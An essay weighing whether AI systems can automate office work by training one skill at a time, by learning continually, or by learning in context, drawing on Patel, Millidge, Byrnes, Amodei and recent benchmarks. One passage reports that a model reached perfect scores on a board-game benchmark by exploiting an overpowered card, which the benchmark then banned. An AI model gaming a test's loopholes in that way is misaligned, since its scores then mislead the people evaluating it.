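The newer argument began as a reply to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge thinks that much of the progress people credit to better algorithms comes from better data. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, which he attributes almost entirely to a bigger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people care about. AI companies pay doctors and PhDs to write questions with worked answers. They also commission RL environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and be scored automatically. Some of these are pixel-perfect copies of sites like Airbnb and Amazon. Two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

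Millidge thinks preparing practice for models by hand looks like a large-scale repeat of the expert systems era, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. He argues that if models need so much hand-prepared practice, they still lack the core learning ability that AGI would need, and that preparing practice for every human skill would be slow and extremely expensive.

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter set out the opposite hypothesis, which takes the same facts as good news for automation:

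1. AI companies identify economically valuable skills that their models lack.
2. They collect data or build training environments for those skills.
3. They include these in the next big training run, so the next models have the skills. Repeating these three steps might automate most jobs within a decade or so, and then go on to new jobs as they appear.
4. Models already generalise to some skills that nobody trained. The commenter's example is Anthropic's Claude, which was getting better at the video game Pokémon without having trained on it. With enough varied training, models might need less and less practice for each new skill, until they can learn from a few examples as people do.
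5. AI is already speeding up coding, and so it is starting to automate the pipeline itself. One could regard the whole automated company as an AGI that learns fast, perhaps faster than a person, though it would still need far more data.
6. Even if models never generalise that well and the automated company never amounts to an AGI, faster AI research should bring whatever new methods are missing within a few years instead of decades.

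The commenter puts substantial weight on this hypothesis but doesn't claim to know which one is right. To support the idea that a company can learn quickly, the commenter says that AI progressed through a range of mathematics in the previous two years that takes human mathematicians several times as long to cover during their schooling.

Patel poses a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon. Either models will soon learn on the job, in which case it is pointless to train them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't close. Someone who accepts the pipeline argument can choose the second option and reply that a company could automate most jobs without AGI in Patel's sense, as long as it can keep adding skills faster than the economy invents new ones.

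The commenter admits that the argument lacks numbers, and wants to know how much it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding are getting, and how far that cost will fall as AI takes over parts of the pipeline. Other open questions are how much models already generalise, which is hard to tell because the companies say little about their training data, and whether they generalise further as they grow and train on more varied material.

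A rough formula shows why these questions matter. If there are $K$ distinct tasks, if the data and environments for one task cost $c$, and if each such set also teaches the model neighbouring tasks, so that it covers $g$ tasks in all, then the total is

$$\text{cost}=\frac{K\,c}{g}$$

Mertens and colleagues studied about 6,000 text-based tasks. If each has a thousand variants, as billing in a hospital differs from billing in a shipping firm, there are 6 million tasks. At an invented price of $100,000 a task, they would cost $600 billion if nothing carries over from one variant to another. If paying for one variant covers a hundred, the cost is $6 billion, about three years of combined revenue for Scale AI and Surge AI at the rates Millidge gives. So Millidge may be right that the project is hopelessly expensive, or badly wrong, depending on $g$, which nobody outside the companies knows.

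The model-training system would reduce $c$, leaving computing time and the user's examples as the main costs. With a low enough $c$, the pipeline would be affordable even if models generalised poorly.

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions the related claim that better RL environments will soon push AI progress above its existing trend, and predicts fairly steady progress instead. Even so, if the trend continues, within three years of the post models could complete half of the easily checked, self-contained software tasks that take a professional a month. The pipeline argument could therefore hold without any acceleration, but the commenter's "decade or so" would then depend on how much office work is easily checked and self-contained.

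### Automating the training itself

The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks that one part of the pipeline matters much more than the rest. He said so in a comment on the post *Sparks of RSI?*, whose author had seen long-running agents improve themselves with little prompting and took this as an early sign of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems make better AI systems.

Nesov considers most such signs irrelevant. He thinks only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work, currently gives language models deep skills in a wide variety of subjects. The first stage of training, on enormous amounts of text, makes a model broad but shallow. Reinforcement learning then deepens one skill at a time, and people have had to choose the skills and set up the training. Learning after release doesn't produce the same depth. For example,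 he says a language model can't learn to play chess well, or become skilled in a new topic in mathematics, just by adapting on the job. So he expects the decisive step to be the automation of routine AI research, in which AI systems apply this kind of training to language models themselves.

On this view, and contrary to Patel, a separate training run for each skill is a strength, because nothing else currently gives a model real depth. What's missing is a machine that carries out the runs, and the model-training system would be very nearly that. But Nesov isn't predicting that it will arrive soon. He considers automated research the most likely route if AGI comes as early as 2026 or 2027, and says that seeing the route more clearly hasn't made that date more probable to him. His median estimate for AGI is 2032 or 2033, and he puts most of his probability on unknown breakthroughs or on abilities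 that appear with scale.

His argument also depends on the task being "verifiable". A program can check who won a chess game, but not whether a supplier's excuse is believable. It is an open question whether a system could find or build a check for work of that kind.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a more modest case in reply to an earlier essay of Patel's. He suggests that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models could do the same through reinforcement learning, using comments from colleagues and their own judgement of their results. Current models do this worse than people because they are less reliable at telling when they have done well, especially after training has pushed them to satisfy their own judgement, and because they need more data to reach the same level of skill. Greenblatt sees both as differences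 of degree that are getting smaller.

He then turns to the podcast production tasks that Patel had complained about. He says simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle them, and an AI could probably run the training loop itself. Nobody has made this into an easy-to-use product yet.

I would expect him to be right about the podcast.

The tasks recur with every episode, past episodes supply examples, and Patel can tell at a glance whether a result is good. Delegating to a trained model is worthwhile under these conditions. Greenblatt adds that for many useful tasks, and he thinks most, the current obstacle is that models get confused, work poorly as agents, or fail in other ordinary ways, rather than that they can't learn on the job.

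### Whether much data can replace few examples

Both the pipeline and Drexler's pooled learning make up for learning little from each example by using many more examples. A learner's speed is roughly the number of examples it sees per day multiplied by what it gains from each. Suppose a trainee sees 100 examples a day and a group of machines sees 10 million. The machines see 100,000 times as many, so even if they gain only 1/10,000 as much from each, they learn ten times as fast. This is how a company could learn mathematics faster than a student while using far more data.

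The calculation works only for tasks where the 10 million examples exist. Software can generate mathematics problems and check the answers continuously, but it has to wait for a court to reach a verdict, or for a reorganised department to operate for a while before anyone can tell whether it works better.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take an enormous amount of data. It responds to the objection that companies would need millions of trajectories, or step-by-step records of people at work, for every job, and that collecting them could take years or decades. Often the missing data are records of how people did the work. For instance, a company may have thousands of finished financial models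 in Excel but nothing that shows how anyone built them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations.

Forethought nevertheless concludes that a shortage of data would slow the automation of most work without preventing it. It expects AI systems to become extremely good at AI research first, inside data centres, and then to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather the data for the rest of the economy in a few months. Forethought answers the objection that a method developed on virtual tasks might fail in real ones by arguing that learning methods generalise well, even though trained networks do not. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the method behind the program AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also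 works for sound and images.

These examples support only part of the conclusion. Each method worked in new domains but still needed a lot of data. AlphaZero could generate that data by playing itself, because both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the Transformer needed a great deal of data in every new medium. Forethought's best example is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory from a modest number of books. The brain shows that a method can learn new subjects from little data, but not that AI researchers, human or artificial, are about to find one.

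Forethought's reply also changes the argument. The pipeline was supposed to work even if models kept learning slowly, but the reply assumes they will learn faster. A company with the new method would already have something very close to the model-training system.

Without the ability to learn from a few examples, the model-training system could still automate a large amount of work, namely tasks that many firms share and that leave plenty of records. It would do much less for work specific to one firm. If a company changes its purchasing rules in March, somebody has to apply them in April, and no other company's data describes them. The system would have to learn the task from the new rules and whatever few examples the company could supply.

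## The argument that workers learn a job without a training run

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argues that training models task by task will not automate office work because offices change their rules all the time. He writes that a worker does a hundred things a day that take judgement and knowledge of the workplace, and that these differ between people and, for the same person, from day to day. He concludes that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job. People are valuable because they pick these things up as they go, without anyone building a training pipeline for each one, which is what the researcher at the dinner proposed for the biologist's macrophages.

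### What an editor learns

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel describes spending more than a hundred hours on small language-model tools for his podcast, which tidied automatic transcripts, picked clips to post or drafted essays with him. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they stayed at that level. Rewriting the prompt produced nothing like the improvement he saw in his staff. His editors became extremely good by noticing small things themselves and thinking about what the audience liked and what excited him. He doubts they would have become so good if someone had had to build a practice environment for each part of their work.

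Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Patel makes the same point about AI agents that leave themselves notes between sessions in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). He thinks the experience eventually has to go into the brain, which for a model means the weights.

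This part of his argument favours the model-training system over a chatbot with a notebook, because training does change the weights. But he would object that what the system learned from one task wouldn't carry over to others. If he tells an editor that a trailer gives away the guest's best line too early, she will fix the trailer. She will probably also choose a different title and leave the line out of the episode summary, though he mentioned neither. A tool trained only to cut trailers would learn only about trailers from the same comment.

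### Setup cost and combining lessons

Patel usually makes two complaints together. The first is about the effort of setup. He says it is "not net-productive" to build a pipeline for every small task peculiar to one laboratory. The second is that people need an AI that learns from comments or from its own experience "and then generalize[s], the way a human does." Making pipelines easier to build would not answer the second complaint, because it is about combining lessons.

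The difference shows up in the number of corrections a person has to give. Suppose a job has $K$ kinds of task, each of which takes $e$ corrections to learn separately, and a fraction $s$ of what there is to learn is common to all of them. Separate models need $Ke$ corrections in total. A single learner that carries its lessons over needs

$$e\,[\,s+K(1-s)\,]$$

because it learns the common part once. With 50 kinds of task, 20 corrections each and 80% in common, separate models need 1,000 corrections and the single learner needs 216. These numbers are invented, and with nothing in common the two totals are equal. A podcast editor's tasks have a lot in common, since the host's taste runs through all of them. A clerk who codes invoices in the morning and books travel in the afternoon has less to carry over. Faster computers change neither total, because the corrections come from people.

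Setting up custom training is already getting easier. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* (2026) describes a company whose customers connect an open-source model to their own software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it on that feedback. The company wants lawyers and doctors to define what good performance is. Harvey and Rogo, which make AI tools for law and finance, already use the platform. The company says it brings their systems closer to the level of experienced professionals at tasks such as analysing certain types of contract. But the company is selling the platform, and its claim concerns recurring, specialised tasks, where custom training has always looked most promising. The claim gives little evidence about whether a model that has learned one firm's contracts is any better at the firm's correspondence.

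### If setup takes minutes

Patel had considered something very like the model-training system by June 2025. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he imagined giving a smarter model some general feedback. The model would then invent checkable practice problems, or a whole environment, and train itself on the skills it lacked, which might feel entirely natural from the outside. He wrote that this "just sounds really hard" and that he did not know how well it would work across different kinds of tasks and feedback.

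The first objection has weakened since then. Pioneer Agent already retrains small text models on their own failures, and some methods skip most of the training run. A commenter on a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points to Sakana AI's work on a network that reads a document and instantly produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model. Producing an adapter normally takes a fine-tuning run.

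Suppose setup takes five minutes and a coordinating agent manages fifty small models for Patel. When he makes his remark about the trailer, the agent works out that it also applies to titles and summaries, writes new examples for those models and retrains them while he has lunch. To Patel this looks much like what the editor did, because the agent has applied the lesson to every relevant task, even though each model does only one.

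All of this depends on the agent realising that a remark about trailers also applies to titles, and remembering it next month. If the agent's own weights never change, it has to keep what it knows about Patel in notes, and he could repeat his saxophone objection. The objection is weaker here because "Never give away the best line" fits in a sentence, and the skill of cutting a trailer, which doesn't, is in the small model's weights. But notes would not be enough where the host's taste is hard to put into words, and Patel thinks much of it is. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

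Alternatively, the agent could retrain itself on the full record of remarks and results. The lessons would then combine in one set of weights, and the system would be producing successive versions of one worker instead of separate tools. The definition of the model-training system allows this, since "edit this podcast" is also a task. A writer who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel's essay, expects continual learning to arrive in roughly this form. Developers would fine-tune every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work, until somebody finds a more elegant method. This commenter gives even odds that flexible learning of that kind will arrive by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel does.

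A single model that learns a whole job has disadvantages that fifty separate tools do not. Further training can damage what the model already knows (catastrophic forgetting), whereas retraining the title-writer can't harm the transcript tool. The single model may also be expensive to run, because a large model runs efficiently only when thousands of requests use the same weights at once. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that one person with a private copy of a large model might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same output. A big company could avoid this by generating enough traffic, and an individual could avoid it if their lessons fitted into a small adapter.

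### Measuring whether lessons carry over

Several benchmarks from 2026 test this directly. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives an agent five streams of work, each with 100 subtasks from one field. After each subtask the agent receives feedback and may write or revise reusable skills, which it keeps for the next one. The benchmark then compares its performance with that of an agent that does every subtask independently:

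$$\Delta=\text{score}_{\text{in sequence}}-\text{score}_{\text{independent}}$$

A $\Delta$ near zero would mean that the agent did no better than if it had started afresh each time. The designers chose and ordered the subtasks partly for their potential to reuse skills, so a good result would be easier to get here than in an office, where successive tasks may have little in common. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa and colleagues, 2026) adds changes in conditions partway through, so a system has to adapt as well as accumulate experience. It allows any method of learning, including retraining, so it could be used to compare keeping notes with updating weights on the same tasks.

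*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closest to the model-training system, because every task in its sequence is a piece of machine-learning research. The agent forms an idea, edits and runs code, produces several solutions and chooses one within a fixed budget. The paper measures how earlier tasks change where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does. The agent's lessons are about training, such as which kind of network copes with small datasets. A system could become very good at training models and still learn nothing about Patel's taste, while a system that trained every model the same way could do well in an office if it remembered every remark. Patel's complaint is about what a worker learns from such remarks, so the best test for it would use a sequence of tasks from one workplace, with one boss.

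### A skill that everyone can copy

Some of Patel's opponents answer him with a version of Drexler's point about pooling, that a model needs to learn a skill only once for every user to have it. Greenblatt gives "learn once deploy many" as one of several ways AI systems will probably make up for learning less from each example. He also expects them to build many practice environments and to spend heavily on computing where feedback is scarce. He thinks they will probably fully automate AI research before they learn on the job as well as the best humans do.

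Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, and he counts sharing knowledge between copies among the great advantages AI will have. But he thinks people underrate how much of a job consists of skills specific to one company. Someone who joins an accounting firm already knows accounting, and spends the first months learning which clients send their receipts late and which partner wants to see every draft.

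But Patel also argues, in the version of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that learning from use would bring diminishing returns, which seems to point the other way. He expects that each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from its work, and that the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would come across anything very important that all the others had missed. If he is right, the supply of new situations in consulting is limited, and a large enough training effort could cover most of them.

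The two claims are compatible if a job has a shared part, which a thousand consultants would soon learn completely, and a local part, which is new at every client but useless elsewhere. Copying the system handles the shared part, though nobody yet knows how large that part is. Each office has to teach its own system the local part, and how much work this takes depends on how many corrections the system needs and whether they carry over. If an office had fifty tools that learned separately, it would have to tell each one that a certain partner wants to see every draft, unless a coordinating agent passed it on.

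Patel's own picture of the future is surprisingly close to Drexler's collection of services. He credits Millidge with suggesting that agents might do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model that absorbs all of it. The agents could be quite specialised, each with a common core of general ability plus what its job requires. Patel accepts this narrowness as long as the central model receives their lessons. He notes that combining many users' changed weights into one model may be harder than updating a single user's copy, but he expects developers to manage it in time.

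### Millidge and the expert systems

Millidge's comparison with expert systems is an argument about whether anyone could build the model-training system with present methods. Experts supply the skill in today's worked examples one field at a time, as they did with the rules of the 1980s. Millidge takes this as a sign that models lack the core of learning, and says in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it moved his forecasts for AGI slightly later.

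The essay also compares newer models to a child whose parents have coached it from birth for one exam, and older models to a child from the jungle. The coached child does far better on the exam, though both have the same natural ability. Coaching is enough if knowledge work is mostly like the exam, but the comparison suggests that test scores can rise a long way without any improvement in the ability to learn.

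Patel adds an example from robotics. With very little practice, a person can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware must be good enough. Yet robotics companies still have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes, because the robots lack a person's ability to learn from so little practice.

A model's need for expensive training on particular tasks doesn't by itself show that it lacks a general ability to learn, since people need training too. An accountant studies worked examples for years before anyone pays for advice. The better evidence of a general ability is that the accountant can then take on a client in an unfamiliar trade without a new course of study. Whether models can do the same depends on what they learn from their practice material.

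Patel put this to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He asked why companies were building environments to teach models individual programs such as Slack if models would soon learn on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, replied that the company does not aim to teach every skill. He said an early language model trained on a narrow collection of fiction had generalised poorly to other kinds of text, and that models generalised well only when developers trained them on text from all over the internet. He expects models to generalise from practice environments in the same way once the environments are varied enough.

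Both explanations fit the spending, and companies might also simply want a product that can use Slack this year. A better test would be to train models on ten, a hundred and a thousand environments and measure each one on office software that none of the environments covered. Steep improvement as the number of environments grows would support Amodei, and no improvement would support Millidge.

Millidge proposes a different experiment, training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same amount of computing each time. If the newer design accounted for most of the progress, he would have to give up his claim about data. He would bet heavily on the data, though he says he could be wrong. Even if he won, the larger question would stay open, because a good learner also does better with better data, as a student does with better textbooks.

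Even if Patel is right that something is missing, some people expect automated AI researchers to find it. Patel calls it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. This seems too quick, since an engineer can design an aeroplane without being able to fly. Research on learning methods also gives fast, measurable results, which suits current training. However, Forethought points out that an AI system is good with existing techniques partly because people have written so much about them, and there would be no such material on a technique it had just invented. It could generate millions of examples for itself, but that would take time and money.

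A system that needed only a few examples of any task would have most of what Millidge says is missing. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that such a system will be built soon, but very little reason to think it would be narrow once it existed.

### Byrnes and the task nobody assigned

Byrnes sets a higher standard than Patel. He uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do what ambitious adults do, including learning new skills and founding and running companies. In 2025 he said that AI was nowhere near doing things like writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. When a reader objected that hardly any people can do that either, Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an illustration of how much was left to achieve, not as a definition.

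He also wrote that if people were like the AI of the time, some other intelligence would have to keep stepping in to assign them tasks and hold the project together. The user of the model-training system has this role. The founder of a small software firm, for example, might notice in the third month that customers ignore the invoicing feature and keep asking about deliveries. She could have ordered a model for invoicing or deliveries at any time, but no one could have ordered one to notice that the firm was in the wrong business, because no one knew there was anything to notice.

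A coordinating agent might take over this role too, and there is some evidence that agents can divide up a loosely stated goal. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising. People still choose the task, and results in this field are unusually easy to measure. This is much less independence than running a company for years would require, but about as much as many junior employees have.

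*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) uses "continual learning" to mean the growth of new knowledge, where each idea makes the next one possible. Many people instead treat it as a problem of losing track of information, which a longer memory would solve. Byrnes says no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what twenty years in a career would. Language models learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote, so they can imitate someone who knows a subject, or the same person after a month of study. But in his view they can't imitate the process of becoming an expert in a field that their training data doesn't contain. That process changes a person's brain over a long time, while a model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

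The essay does not rule out continual learning by a model-training system. Byrnes says that if a program kept gathering data and training a model on it, any continual learning would come from that program and not from imitation, and that whether this could work is outside his subject. His other remarks suggest that he doubts it. He predicts that a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, and elsewhere he has explained that they would make mistakes, train on them and grow more confident in them. But an office is not closed, and clients and colleagues would point out many of the system's mistakes. Byrnes's argument therefore applies more to founding a new science than to learning how a firm handles late suppliers.

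Byrnes describes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Researchers would train a language model on data with everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, because each concept makes sense only to a reader who has already absorbed others. One commenter thinks a model could eventually write itself explanations good enough to build on. When they discussed this in March 2026, nobody had tried the experiment.

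To test the model-training system, the experiment would need another arm in which the system could also train on the textbooks. If the model failed with the books in its prompt but succeeded after training, Byrnes would be right about prompts, and the system would supply what he says they lack. If it failed both times, frozen weights would not be the only problem.

### Six months with a video editor

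In June 2025 Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

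When Patel described the same editor to Amodei in the February 2026 interview, Amodei said he had a hunch that AI could do the job in one to three years. He thought it might manage this by looking through past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and by asking the staff questions, with no training run for that podcast. Both men seem to accept the test, but their estimates of when AI will pass it differ by several years.

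Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a bolder prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about it as a future development. He expects companies to release partial versions first, so a six-month trial with an editor is more informative than any announcement.

The same trial could separate his two complaints. One copy of the model-training system would work on the podcast for six months and keep everything it learned. Another would keep the individual tools it had trained but, at the end of each month, forget every remark used to train them. If both did equally well in the sixth month, combining lessons would matter less than Patel thinks, and most of what his tools lacked would have been easy setup.

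## The view that one broadly trained model makes task-by-task training unnecessary

In Amodei's guess about the podcast editor, a general model learns what it needs from the material it is given, without a training run for the podcast. On this view, the biologist doesn't need a macrophage detector either. She would show the model a few circled cells, say what she wants and give it the other slides.

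People who hold this view think the model-training system solves a problem that is going away. They would also call it the wrong test of generality, because a model that could learn any task from its prompt would be completely general even if it never trained another model. Needing to train a new model every time would only show that the starting model couldn't learn the task directly.

### Learning with fixed weights

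Before 2020, developers usually trained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned a copy for each task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of text. A user could then put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model would often solve the next one. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, say that GPT-3 often beat carefully fine-tuned models. OpenAI's 2020 account was more modest, and fine-tuned models still did better on many standard tests. The surprise was that one model did passably at dozens of tasks without being fine-tuned for them.

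Suppose a bookkeeper types in four restaurant bills with the account each belongs to, then a fifth bill without one. The model's weights don't change. As the model reads, it computes temporary lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. At each layer it keeps two of these lists, a key and a value. When it reaches the fifth bill, it computes another list, the query, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. Everything the model has learned from the four bills is in these stored keys and values, called the KV cache.

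A small calculation shows why this counts as learning. Let each example be an input $x_i$, written as a list of numbers, with a numerical answer $y_i$. An ordinary training run might fit a model that predicts $w\cdot x$, starting from $w=0$. One step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The trained model's answer for a new input $x$ is then

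$$w\cdot x=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

A simplified attention layer that adds up its values without first rescaling the matches computes exactly the same sum if its keys are the $x_i$, its values are $\eta y_i$ and its query is $x$. It gives the answer that a short training run would have given, without changing any weights. *AhaBench* (2026) notes that researchers have used regression problems like this one to find out which learning methods a transformer can carry out in its activations. A large language model may not work this way on restaurant bills.

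Another account, which *AhaBench* also mentions, treats the model as guessing which task the examples come from. If $D$ stands for the examples and $\theta$ for a possible task, the probability of an answer $y$ to a new input $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{\theta}p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D),\qquad p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The term $p(\theta)$ is the probability the model assigns to each task before it gets any examples. This is its inductive bias, which comes from pretraining. For example, four bills might fit both the rule "meals with clients are a business expense" and the rule "bills from a Tuesday are a business expense". A model pretrained on a lot of bookkeeping text will choose the first rule. The same bias makes it slow to learn the rules of a firm that treats Tuesdays differently.

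### How well current models do it

Recognising a familiar kind of task is easier than learning something new. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder ability with 500 expert-written documents containing knowledge that models could hardly have met in training, such as the legal system of an invented country. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks based on these documents, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a separate check without the documents, the rate was below 1%, so the models did learn something from them. The solve rate probably understates how much they learned, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion nine times in ten would meet all 17 only about 17% of the time.

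The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required finding a pattern in experimental data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. Finding a pattern in data is the part of the test most like learning from a few examples, since the other documents mostly spell out their rules. The best model scored 19.3% on *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test from Tencent and Fudan University built on everyday material such as messy group chats. An office manager's evidence about a late supplier would look much like this material.

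These scores date from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. In the second setting, it used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, which makes it more sample-efficient than most people at these games. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't call Astra an AGI.

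Models have also become better at learning from repeated attempts, though the improvement is less dramatic. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played an obscure board game repeatedly and took notes, but their scores stayed roughly flat. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI then banned the card.

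The tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* are closer to office work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have cryptic names, and the table names change halfway through. An agent that learns the layout needs fewer queries per question. Across all the benchmark's tasks, the best system in the June 2026 paper kept the whole history in its prompt and achieved about a quarter of the improvement that experience could have given it. Systems with special memory software did worse, and agents commonly failed because they still relied on an early wrong conclusion after feedback had contradicted it.

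### The laboratories' bet

Amodei hopes that varied practice environments will strengthen learning of this kind, as varied text did for language models. Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that builds RL environments, had made the same comparison in June 2025, and expected that training on thousands of environments would produce models that adapt to a new task after a few tries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimated that RL training would need around 10,000 years' worth of tasks to use as much computing power as pretraining. They doubted that even this would automate all labour, because skill at software projects with precise specifications might not extend to management.

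Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives Patel's version of the bet. A model needs perhaps a million times as much data as a person during training, but the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care how fast the model learns within a session, and that speed keeps improving. If employees become useful after six months, a long enough context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) could hold all six months of experience, so nobody would need to update the model's weights on the job.

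Patel thinks it is an open question whether the bet will pay off. Amodei had told him that a model may perform worse when its developers train it on short contexts and serve it on long ones. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Developers also can't build a replayable simulation of an election or a court case. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, makes much the same complaint as Millidge, that models gain skills through laborious work in one domain at a time. Even after pretraining on the public web, a model struggled to write in styles that many editors could manage. Ng's complaint is about how general the models are, and he expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

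### The price of a growing memory

Keeping six months of work in a prompt takes a lot of memory. Patel illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers, and for every token each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes a number:

$$80\times(8+8)\times128\times2=327{,}680\ \text{bytes}\approx320\ \text{KB}$$

Training stores far less. The weights take up 16 bits each, and Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for

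$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16}{15\times10^{12}}\approx0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

The cache uses about 35 million times as much storage per prompt token as the weights use per training token. This helps explain why models learn so quickly from a prompt. A model has almost word-for-word access to a purchasing rule that appears once in its prompt, but it usually retains very little of a rule that appeared once in its training text.

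The cache for a million tokens of context would take up about 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights occupy. A new employee who took in 50,000 tokens each working day would reach about 6 million tokens in six months, which would need a 2-terabyte cache. Thousands of users can share one set of weights, but each needs a separate cache. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the text behind a token takes only a few bytes and software can rebuild the cache from it, though the model then has to read everything again. Developers can also compress the cache or have the model look at only part of it, and Patel doesn't think the design of the network is the main obstacle.

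He is more bothered that the lessons disappear with the cache when a session ends. Patel estimates that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its computing to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model.

The usual workaround is for the model to write notes, and *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on a copy of the LessWrong forum, argues that this will be enough for most purposes. Its example is a context window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which can shorten the old notes and carry on. The essay predicts that note-taking will improve because developers can train for it directly, by scoring how well a fresh copy of the model works from the notes. Epoch AI's autumn results support that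 prediction, but they don't answer Patel's saxophone objection, because a board game mostly involves rules and plans that a player can put into words.

### Writing a session into the weights

A method called on-policy self-distillation tries to keep what a model learned in a session without keeping the session. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher has worked examples in its prompt, and the student sees only the task. The student attempts the task, and the method then compares, token by token, what each would have written next. Training reduces

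$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $x$ is the task, $c$ is the extra material that only the teacher sees, $y$ is the student's attempt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities for the next token, and $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ gives the teacher's, which the update leaves alone. KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree.

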